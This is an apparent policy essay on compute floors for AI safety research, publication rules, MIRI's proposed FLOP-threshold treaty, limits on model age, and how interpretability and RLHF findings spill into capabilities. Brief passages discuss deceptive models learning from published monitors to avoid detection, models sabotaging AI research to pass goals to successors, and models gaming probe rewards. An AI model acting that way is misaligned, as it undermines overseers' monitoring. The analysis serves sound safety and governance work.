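Publishing can even attract people to capabilities research, because many scientists want their peers to see their work. DeepMind and the early OpenAI let researchers publish partly in order to hire them. Someone raised this point with one of the plan's authors on a podcast. According to a reader connected with the podcast, the author found it compelling and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation, not transparency. This is a substantial concession, but it hurts the safety pool less than the wider plan, because other rules in the domestic scheme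 limit the compute available for capabilities. Publication only has to keep the safety hours from being diverted back to capabilities work.

A company could also publish vaguely. Another reader imagined an Indian company that releases a paper about training data meant to make its model smoother to use. Academics suspect the model has also become smarter, but the paper is too general for them to reconstruct the work. By the time American officials raise the issue with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have probably copied the technique, and everyone drops the issue.

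Requiring teams that use the pool to publish their code would make this harder, since code is much more specific than a paper. But the exceptions might still cover the valuable part of the code. If a safety team improves a model by changing its architecture, the company could withhold the code for that change. Auditors would need the power to override exceptions agreed in advance, as well as to refuse new ones.

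### What the 25% floor would do to capabilities research

The group's projection combines the 25% minimum for safety research with its 70% minimum for serving outside customers, which leaves 5% of the company's compute for capabilities research. The group also assumes that one fifth of the safety compute acts as capabilities compute through spillover. This adds another 5%, so the effective share for capabilities is 10%. The company would make the same capabilities progress with no safety pool and 90% of its compute serving customers.

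The same sum works for other assumptions. If F is the floor in percent and s is the fraction of safety compute that acts as capabilities compute, then with 70% reserved for customers

effective capabilities share = (30 − F) + s × F.

| Fraction of safety compute that acts as capabilities compute | Effective share with a 5% floor | Effective share with a 25% floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
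| One fifth | 26% | 10% |
| Half | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| All | 30% | 30% |

The group can start with a 5% floor because a bad guess about spillover changes little at that level. The guess matters a lot at 25%, where, under the group's assumption, half of the remaining capabilities effort comes from the safety pool. Halving the spillover would then slow a company as much as halving its official capabilities budget.

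The table treats each company separately, but publication would let companies use each other's findings. Suppose three companies of equal size each produce spillover worth 5% of their compute. If none of their findings overlapped, each company could draw on 15% instead of 5%, and its effective share would be 20%. Some findings would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the group does not say whether its 5% allows for this effect. Each company could also use the safety research of all three, which matters because a secret safety technique protects only the models of the company that found it.

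The group ran its assumptions through its own model of AI progress. The projection starts when AI can do all software engineering, which the members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. The group concludes that most of the extra time from fixed shares comes while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer the delay to come later, when the risks are higher and more capable AI could help with safety research. Raising the floor then would not help much, because only 5% would be left to take from capabilities. Regulators would instead have to reduce the spillover or increase the share for customers.

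### Publishing all frontier research

The published pool is a modest version of an idea the group had proposed a month earlier. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group's scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", describes how this might happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries could inspect. They would then gradually raise a shared limit on capabilities. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project named "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

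On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher describes a principle under which everyone can see whatever an AI company's researchers can see, such as training code or architecture designs, and can run the same experiments as those researchers. Customer data stays private, and so do the weights, which even the researchers can't look at directly.

Under such a regime, a company would gain little by calling a capabilities project safety research, because both kinds of research would be public. Governments would look at what everyone was doing and agree to ban whatever seemed too dangerous. A domestic safety pool differs because it exists alongside private compute, so a company can combine the published findings with secrets its rivals don't have.

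The METR researcher likes the idea because it is hard to work without it. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, evaluators had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. They couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail and see where the answer led. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' replies, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss them. A friend compared the exercise to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors.

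If the safety pool's research were public, outsiders could notice problems they hadn't thought to ask about. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and a reason to complain. They could object when a company followed the wording of a vague rule but ignored its purpose.

But the METR researcher calls total transparency "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. AI Futures Project is also cautious about acting alone. Within the United States, it recommends publishing only safety research, although it says the case for secrecy depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway.

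Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, criticised the wider plan for weakening property rights and commercial incentives. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that the plan's policies would cut AI companies' profits dramatically compared with an unrestricted race. It does not treat this as a flaw, because the policies are meant to give companies less reason to race. A domestic pool would cost companies less, since most of their compute would stay private. Still, a company that earns less can buy fewer chips, so setting aside 25% of its compute would support less safety research.

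Krier also argued that algorithms matter less than they used to, because more of the recent progress has come from extra compute. If he is right, the public would learn less from published algorithms than the group hopes, and rivals would gain less from them too. Publication would then be less dangerous but also a weaker deterrent.

### What publication gives away

People who would misuse an insight can also read it once it is published. One reader who discussed Plan A worried that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, dangerously capable. Secret projects could benefit as well. Plan A estimates that governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, but somebody might secretly run published algorithms on the other 1.5%. It calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.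 That estimate offers little reassurance about a domestic publication rule, which would come without any international tracing of chips.

Another reader wanted the opposite policy, with security clearances for advanced AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they know. That reader feared someone would publish an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous system could run on modest hardware, which rules about large data centres would not cover. A defender of the plan replied that secrecy would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the companies' arguments that their systems are safe.

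Publishing gives away less if companies could not have kept the results secret anyway. The group, which says it has no special expertise in security, makes a very rough guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to others under total transparency. Its guess falls to 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary and released redacted reports, and to 14% if they were sealed inside the data centre. If these guesses are even roughly right, partial secrecy protects much less than companies might hope, and sealing researchers inside the data centre would make their work miserable.

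Some safety results are dangerous to publish even if they do nothing for capabilities. Safety researchers look for ways to make models misbehave, and a reader can try out a new attack the day it is published. Computer security researchers partly solve this problem by telling the software's maker first and publishing after a fixed delay. Google's Project Zero usually allows 90 days. A delay would work for a flaw in a model's guardrails that the company can repair, but not for a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because good answers to the test questions would still be dangerous years later.

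Publishing a monitor can also weaken it. If the four researchers describe the pattern that reveals a guess, that description may end up in later models' training data. A model capable of deception might learn from it how to avoid detection.

Appeals to the auditors could handle many of these cases. Advances in capabilities that are themselves dangerous, such as a better way to train models to find security holes, are harder to handle. Under their instructions, the auditors would have to publish these results, which could cause serious harm. They could instead keep the results secret and forbid the company to use them in its products, but they would then have to check the company's private compute as well.

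A publication rule might also change which research companies do. The group acknowledges that total transparency could encourage "safety theater", because companies would avoid studies that might make them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour in their own models. A company could meet a 25% floor with harmless projects and publish everything. Donating the compute to nonprofits would help, provided the company doesn't choose only friendly ones, since outsiders have less reason to protect its reputation.

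The group's own main worry is that companies will keep their production code out of published experiments. That would matter little to a team studying how models represent falsehoods, because the team could use an older model or one that anyone can download. But a team checking whether a company's training process teaches its next model to cheat needs the real process, and publishing it would show rivals how the company trains its models.

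The company could run the second project on its private compute, but the hours would not count toward the floor. They would come out of the last 5%, where the project would compete with capabilities research. If the project needed 1% of the company's compute, it would take a fifth of what was left for capabilities, and managers would be tempted to cancel it. The publication rule could therefore produce plenty of safety research but prevent some of the most relevant work.

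More exceptions would help that team, but each one would make capabilities research easier to hide. The group's alternative, in which auditors estimate what a company gains from private safety research, avoids this problem but requires much harder judgements. The group is unsure how to weigh these tradeoffs, and recommends that government and companies pilot a floor of roughly 5% to 20% to work out the details. During the pilot, auditors could compare the published experiments with the code that companies use. If the experiments mostly rely on methods the companies have abandoned, regulators should allow more redactions before they raise the floor.

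## The case for limiting only what can be counted or listed

When chips are approved by purpose, the team that wants them also writes the description of the project. Every exception to a publication rule similarly gives a company another way to hide capabilities research. Some people conclude that the rules should not depend on purpose at all. If safety research is exempt from a limit, people whose work comes near the limit will describe it as safety research, and a regulator will rarely be able to prove them wrong. Disputes about chips, operations and dates are easier to settle, because two inspectors who count the same thing should get the same number.

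A countable limit also gives companies some protection from their regulator. AI Futures Project points out that a limit on compute applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a breach, but outsiders could expose that more easily than a biased judgement about how risky a company is.

### MIRI's agreement

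The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has a detailed proposal of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. MIRI's reason, given in its *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The agreement would not create a safety pool, but it would apply to any pool in a member country. Its main limits are on the size of training runs.

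| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it first |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Training here means any process that adjusts a model's weights, so fine-tuning counts as well as training from scratch. Developers can't shrink the total by using less precise arithmetic, because each operation still counts in full. The lower limit for older models is there because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had released the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using the released models, but they might stop anyone from improving them much.

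The agreement also limits unmonitored hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be poorly suited to a forbidden run. The Center for AI Safety's 256 A100s are equivalent to about 81 H100s, five times the limit.

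One of the definitions makes purpose almost irrelevant. If someone exceeds the training limits without permission, the coalition assumes they were trying to build superintelligence. A team that trained an oversized model to study deception could not use that purpose as a defense.

For runs in the middle band, the developer's government must submit all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the coalition's staff supervised access to the data. Inspectors at the facility then check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist, which the coalition has explicitly permitted. Anyone who invents a technique has to get it onto the whitelist before using it in a large run, whereas under an ordinary ban a regulator has to notice a dangerous technique and forbid it. Until a technique is listed, it stays barred without anyone having to prove that it is dangerous.

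The agreement restricts research as well as training, because limits on training would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less compute. The restrictions cover training methods that would greatly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or cut the compute it needs, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A division of the coalition's technical body classifies this research as "controlled", which governments monitor, or "banned", which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted if it doesn't advance general abilities.

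The agreement's research restrictions can't rely on counting alone. Someone has to decide whether a project would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and the agreement would place embedded auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. When a reader asked how officials would draw the boundary, a member of the team behind the agreement replied that they did not have good answers yet. The agreement would require fewer judgements because officials would rule on kinds of research in advance instead of on each research team's intentions. But a researcher with a borderline project could still argue that it belonged to a permitted kind.

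### Who keeps the list and what safety work it allows

The technical body writes the whitelist, and its Director-General proposes changes. The United States and China, the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, appoint the Director-General and can each veto the technical body's decisions. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. Those changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them.

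An earlier, more permissive version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a developer go ahead with a run in the middle band if the agency had not replied within thirty days, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer. The November agreement requires written approval from both countries' inspectors, so a delay now holds up the run. The same revision introduced the whitelist.

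Under these rules, safety researchers could still run and examine existing models on monitored chips, and could train with up to 10²² FLOP without asking, as long as they stayed out of restricted research. By the approximation given earlier, that is enough to train a 70-billion-weight model on a further 24 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning experiments need. The four interpretability researchers looking for the pattern behind a model's guesses would have little trouble, because they mostly study a model that already exists.

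For larger work, the technical body can grant exemptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exemption can allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP or create a presumption of approval in the middle band. So even this agreement has exemptions that depend on purpose. As protection, an international body grants them, and either the United States or China can block them. The earlier draft required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council for exemptions.

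### Limits on the use of finished models

MIRI's thresholds apply to training, but a finished model can also do research. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder if capabilities kept rising. Their assessment already looks outdated, since METR guessed in autumn 2026 that AI had caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

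AI Futures Project has suggested several limits that would cover research by finished models. The simplest is the full pause described earlier, which allows only inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Nobody has to decide whether an experiment is safety research, because the company isn't allowed to run any experiments.

The group sees two gaps in the pause. A company that expects a pause could generate training data beforehand and use it afterward, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. But the company could not train a new frontier model during the pause.

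The group's 70% minimum would let research continue on a smaller scale, and the group thinks it could slow frontier progress without a separate rule for safety compute. The rule would have to define an outside customer, though, because a company could pay a friendly firm to produce and grade training data with the company's model, then buy the data back. A company could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customer data. Auditors would have to check that the customers were real, which still seems easier than checking that a research project was sincere.

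The group's other main proposal sets a minimum age for the models that help with AI research. Its best guess is nine months from the end of training. A model that finished training on 1 March could serve the public that month but could not help to build its successor until December. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much shorter rule of the same type.

An age limit would let society see what a model can do before the company uses it to speed up research. It would also delay any chance for a model to sabotage AI research and pass its own goals on to its successor. The limit has little downside if AI turns out to be a poor researcher, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to object. In the group's modelling, an age limit allows faster progress than fixed shares of compute while AI is weak and slower progress once it is strong, which is when the group most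 wants the delay.

The date is easy to check, but an auditor would also have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research. Repairing a program that loads training data probably should count, while writing a holiday rota for the same team should not. The group thinks auditors could learn to make these distinctions with practice.

Ideally, the group would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from the age limit. The newest model may be the best available monitor of other models, and evaluators can hardly find out whether it can do AI research without letting it try. But the group would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

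It also suggests a compromise in which a company could do safety research only within its published safety allocation. A manager could no longer save a private capabilities project by calling it safety research, since private safety research would be forbidden too. This makes the safety-only pool easier to defend, but it rules out any safety work that the company can't publish.

### Size as a fence

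A charity or a company could apply the same thinking to its own pool by limiting the size of jobs. A small cluster limits job size even without a written rule. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the Center for AI Safety's 256 A100s perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a 48-hour job. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeating that run with the same methods would take the cluster about 20 years running nonstop, so applicants could not use it to build a model of that size from scratch, whatever they wrote on the form.

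The protection disappears as the pool grows. A safety pool of 250,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in less than three days at the same 40% efficiency. A pool of that size would need an explicit limit on each run. Administrators would also have to count jobs that continue from one another's saved weights as a single run, or a team could split a large run into permitted pieces.

Even a well-enforced limit would miss many diversions. In the earlier example, a researcher took 10,000 GPU-hours from a safety project to train a model on programming exercises. On A100s that is about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the threshold for approval in MIRI's agreement. MIRI can reasonably ignore a job of this size because it is trying to prevent superintelligence, but the manager of a safety-only pool can't ignore the loss of a fifth of that project's hours.

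### What small jobs can achieve

The harder problem for a size limit is that small experiments can produce better algorithms. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, was introduced in a 2017 paper whose largest model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The charity's cluster could train that model in about 12 minutes, and the run would have been about 400 times smaller than those that need approval under MIRI's agreement. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

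Ordinary progress in algorithms would also make a fixed limit less effective. The same report cites a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after less than three years of progress, the charity's cluster could match GPT-4 in one year instead of 20. To hold capabilities steady, a regulator would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, until it applied to ordinary home computers.

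A large pool could also run many small experiments. The 250,000 H100s in the example could complete a run of just under 10²² FLOP about every 100 seconds, or more than 800 a day. MIRI's definition treats a large-scale search for the best training settings as a single run, so an inspector has to decide which experiments belong to the same search, and the count again depends on what the researchers were trying to do.

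Improving an existing model can take even less compute. A further 100 million tokens of training data is plenty for a carefully chosen set of programming exercises, and training a model with 70 billion weights on that much data takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or some 22 minutes on the charity's cluster. A better prompt changes no weights, so it adds nothing to the training total, however much it improves the model's answers.

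Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes the general objection that factors other than compute affect a model's capabilities and risks. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute as the best substitute they have. They set the thresholds low to leave a margin and restrict research on algorithms. They also have the technical body test new models, so that it can lower the thresholds if small training runs start to produce dangerous models.

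Much therefore depends on the restrictions on algorithm research, which are also the hardest to enforce because a few people with common hardware could break them unnoticed. The report's main reason for thinking they could be enforced is that frontier research needs rare skills. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to know many of them and interview them. This might work for a treaty that stops the whole field, but it is less help to the manager of a safety-only pool, whose users are allowed to experiment on models.

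### Safety work that the limits rule out

Answering some safety questions requires training a large new model. Suppose a team wants to know whether leaving stories about deceptive AI out of the training data makes a model more honest. It can try this on small models, but the effect may differ in a large one. The team can't remove the stories from a model that has already learned them, so it would have to train a large model from scratch. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so even a test at that scale would need an exemption under MIRI's agreement.

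The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* takes the objection further, describing alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and capabilities as "almost inseparable". It argues that alignment research is unlikely to flourish while capabilities research is on hold, and cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when people concerned about alignment had no general-purpose AI to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments.

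The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a pause today would leave researchers with many powerful models they barely understand and could study for years under MIRI's rules. An inference-only pause would be much worse for them, since a company's own safety team could not run any experiments. An outside group could presumably buy access as a customer and test how a model behaves, but it could not look inside the model.

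Another critic of MIRI's agreement argued that, besides time, alignment research needs money, talent, compute and more capable AI assistants, and that a ban on AI research would reduce most of these. A defender replied that a government safety team short of compute could apply to the international body, which could ask independent experts whether the request was justified. That would probably work for a few large, well-connected projects, but it seems less promising for a graduate student with an odd idea. It would also bring back the need to judge a project's purpose.

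People disagree about how much safety research would lose if a pause kept stronger models from researchers, usually because they disagree about how alignment research will succeed. Scher and colleagues think it would be an irresponsible gamble to count on early human-level AI to solve alignment, because that AI might be untrustworthy or not clever enough. If they are right, safety research would lose little. AI Futures Project expects stronger models to help, so it would rather slow down late.

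Counted limits can also discourage safer methods. If developers found a training method that was ten times less efficient but much easier to monitor, a FLOP limit would penalise them for using it. AI Futures Project would eventually prefer limits on the risk each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors, because those would reward companies for choosing the safer method. It concedes that companies would press the assessors to call their models safe, and that counted rules are harder to game.

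Lists and numerical limits also need constant updating. Five months after the agreement appeared, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit to the definition of a monitored cluster, because someone could have trained a model across many clusters that each fell below the original limit. Updating a whitelist may be slower, as either the United States or China could block an addition for reasons unrelated to safety. These delays would most affect new safety techniques, since a list of approved techniques favours older ones.

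A rule can combine a limit on quantity with a test of purpose. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, suggests that an international project should have sole control only over training runs that exceed a high FLOP threshold and aim at dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. The note argues that officials could enforce this without an exact definition, just as courts punish financial fraud although no law lists every form of it. Few companies could afford runs that large, so inspectors could watch each one closely, and a company that could earn well from permitted models would risk a lot by cheating.

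The same combination could work in a safety-only pool. A reviewer would read the code and data of any job that exceeded a certain size or trained one of the company's best models, and all other jobs would start automatically. Reviewers would have far fewer projects to judge, and applicants could not avoid review by wording their applications carefully. But no one would review small experiments on older models, including those that might lead to the next big improvement in algorithms.

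## Whether interpretability and alignment findings also improve models

Small safety experiments have already helped people design new kinds of model. In the best-documented case, interpretability researchers at Anthropic worked out how language models pick up a pattern from their input text. Within a year, a group based mainly at Stanford used that finding to help design a rival to the transformer. Nobody diverted any compute, and a reviewer for a safety-only pool would have had no reason to reject the original work. How much this kind of spillover should worry the pool's managers depends on what the designers took from the research.

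### From induction heads to new architectures

A transformer contains many attention heads, components that compare each token with the tokens before it and copy information from the ones that match. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If a novel mentions "Mrs Dalloway" on its first page and "Mrs" comes up again later, an induction head finds the token that followed "Mrs" last time and makes "Dalloway" more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token a record of the one before it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even if they never appeared together in training.

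Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, for safety reasons, because it makes it harder to foresee what a model will do after a long prompt. They suspected that induction heads cause most of it. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improved. Switching them off greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on an artificial prediction task without their induction heads. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model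 with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance.

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues at Stanford (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, trained tiny two-layer models on two puzzles. In the induction-head puzzle, the model reads 30 symbols and must repeat the one that came after a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must give the number paired with a given letter.

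| Type of layer | Induction-head puzzle (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5 | 25 |
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6 | 86 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8 | 78 |
| H3, the new design | 100 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100 | 100 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could neither remember what followed a particular event nor compare tokens across the text, so they built H3 to do both. One part of the H3 layer holds the last few tokens, another can hold a token for the rest of the text, and multiplications between them make the comparisons. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On ordinary web text, a 125-million-weight H3 model scored 21.0, a transformer of the same size scored 20.6, and the better of the two older designs scored 24.0.

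Interpretability made a real but limited contribution, mainly by giving the designers a reason to take two simple puzzles seriously. Fu and colleagues say their puzzles were inspired by Olsson and colleagues' work, and they cite its argument that the ability to solve such puzzles explains most in-context learning. But they credit associative recall to a 2016 paper, published a year before the transformer was introduced. They describe the layer itself as loosely inspired by linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute and that other researchers had already developed. Much of the speed came from FlashConv, a GPU programming technique unrelated to interpretability.

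Another comparison in the same paper makes interpretability's contribution look even smaller. When the group put two ordinary attention layers back into H3, perplexity fell to 19.6, better than the transformer. But the older Gated State Spaces design scored 19.8 with two attention layers, although it had failed the puzzles without them. The group scaled up the H3 hybrid to 2.7 billion weights, and most of its advantage over the older designs without attention apparently didn't depend on the new layer.

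Two months later, an overlapping group published *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). They describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. They made the puzzles harder and used them to identify which properties of attention mattered. They then built Hyena, a more general version of H3 that also draws on established methods for multiplying large matrices quickly. With 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% fewer training operations. But it was about one five-hundredth the size of GPT-3, and the gain might not have held at a larger scale.

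A good puzzle helps designers because testing a model on it takes so little compute. Fu and colleagues trained each tiny model on 5,000 examples, going through them 200 times. By the approximation given earlier, that takes roughly 5 × 10¹² FLOP, which an A100 could in theory finish in a fraction of a second. A designer can discard dozens of bad ideas this way before starting a real training run, and no limit on job size would catch these tests.

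*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention and traces later GPU code to FlashConv. It also notes that H3 still applied the same fixed rule to every token. Tri Dao, one of H3's lead designers, and Albert Gu removed that limit in Mamba, which they published in December 2023 and tested on an induction-head puzzle, among other tasks. By October 2025, IBM was releasing language models that combined Mamba layers with attention. The leading companies no longer publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether the most capable models use anything from this line of research.

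People worried about AI risk were discussing H3 by 2023, when the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented it as the first real example of a danger that had seemed theoretical. The post argued that H3 was unlikely to bring advanced AI much closer, but that it was still a reason for caution in publishing. A reply objected that no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and that hand-built structure rarely stays useful as models scale. That objection was reasonable in 2023, but the spread of Mamba hybrids has since weakened it. The reply also made a point that still holds. If very few such advances last, past cases are little help in predicting the next one, and a single lasting advance could matter a great deal.

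A broader definition of interpretability gives more examples of findings that improved models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, credits studies of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. Some of those studies concern attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, include a small adjustment to attention that addresses these sinks. But efficiency researchers did much of this work, so it is stronger evidence that understanding models helps people improve them than that safety researchers are responsible for the improvements.

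### Training on a model's internal signals

With H3, someone had to turn a finding into an architecture. More recent research uses a model's internal signals directly in training, so a safety finding can change a model in fewer steps. The four researchers who want to detect when a model states a guess as fact have a close real counterpart at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used signals of this kind to train Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, to make fewer false statements.

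The researchers began with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the results of those checks. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, Gemma keeps, withdraws or corrects it. Other probes grade the withdrawal or correction, and the grade is the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

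The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and kept the best. Of the 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which improved the text that followed. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 from the trained model making fewer false statements in the first place. Attaching the probes and corrections to the untrained model reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

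Prasad and colleagues report that scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Based on that evidence, the project would comply with the charity's rule against general capabilities work.

The method is harder to approve for the safety-only pool. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers easily. Good research plans are much harder to reward because somebody has to judge them. Each reward from the probes costs about one ninetieth as much as one from Gemini with its web searches. Prasad and colleagues hope that others will use internal signals "to intentionally design models with desirable capabilities". They tested the method only on hallucinations, so their work doesn't show whether it would produce better research plans. If it did, the capability gain could be much larger than the safety gain that justified the project.

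Training on a probe also carries a safety risk. The probe is meant to show what a model represents internally, but the model could learn to score well on the probe while remaining unreliable in ways the probe doesn't detect. Prasad and colleagues reduce this risk by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training, so changes to the trained model's internal activity can't directly raise its reward. The model could still learn to write text that produces false probe readings. A reviewer therefore has to estimate the safety gain as carefully as the capability gain.

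Researchers can also steer a model without training it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattering the user. Adding or subtracting the vector while the model runs strengthens or weakens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows these vectors through the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. For each of four personas, including an evil one and a sycophantic one, the experimenters collected 100 answers and had another model score how strongly each showed the trait. They then compared steered and unsteered answers.

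Steering a model to be less sycophantic seems to do little for its capabilities, since it doesn't make the model better at subjects like chemistry. But steering might also work on persistence, and a more persistent agent would finish more long tasks. As with the probes, the worry is that someone else will apply the technique to a trait that improves capabilities.

### Human feedback

The most commercially important case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes from alignment research. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Some of RLHF's pioneers saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge.

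In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was much better at doing what users asked, though it had no more knowledge than GPT-3. The training lowered scores on several public benchmarks until OpenAI mixed in some ordinary text prediction. A reviewer who measured capability by benchmarks would have seen little or no gain, even though customers would have reported a large one.

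The training also took little compute. For the 175-billion-weight version, the final stage took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The Center for AI Safety's cluster could supply that in a single 48-hour job. The run would fall below the approval threshold in MIRI's agreement, although the agreement's restrictions on research might still cover the method.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano responded to the charge that his work on RLHF at OpenAI had helped speed up AI. He argued that researchers need a basic solution before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious alignment methods use the same ingredients. He thought that imitation, in which a model learns from good examples, worked nearly as well commercially, and that others would have developed RLHF soon anyway. His wild guess was that his work from 2017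 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* two months after the release of ChatGPT, which critics took as evidence against him. In the comments, one critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. Christiano replied that the public had not noticed how good language models had become until OpenAI put one on a free and convenient website. He thought a model trained on good sample conversations would have had much the same effect.

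Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the extra money might bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer. The critic thought it would speed up AI three to five times as much as average investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI. Combining the two guesses gives a speedup of 3 to 10 weeks, although the critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

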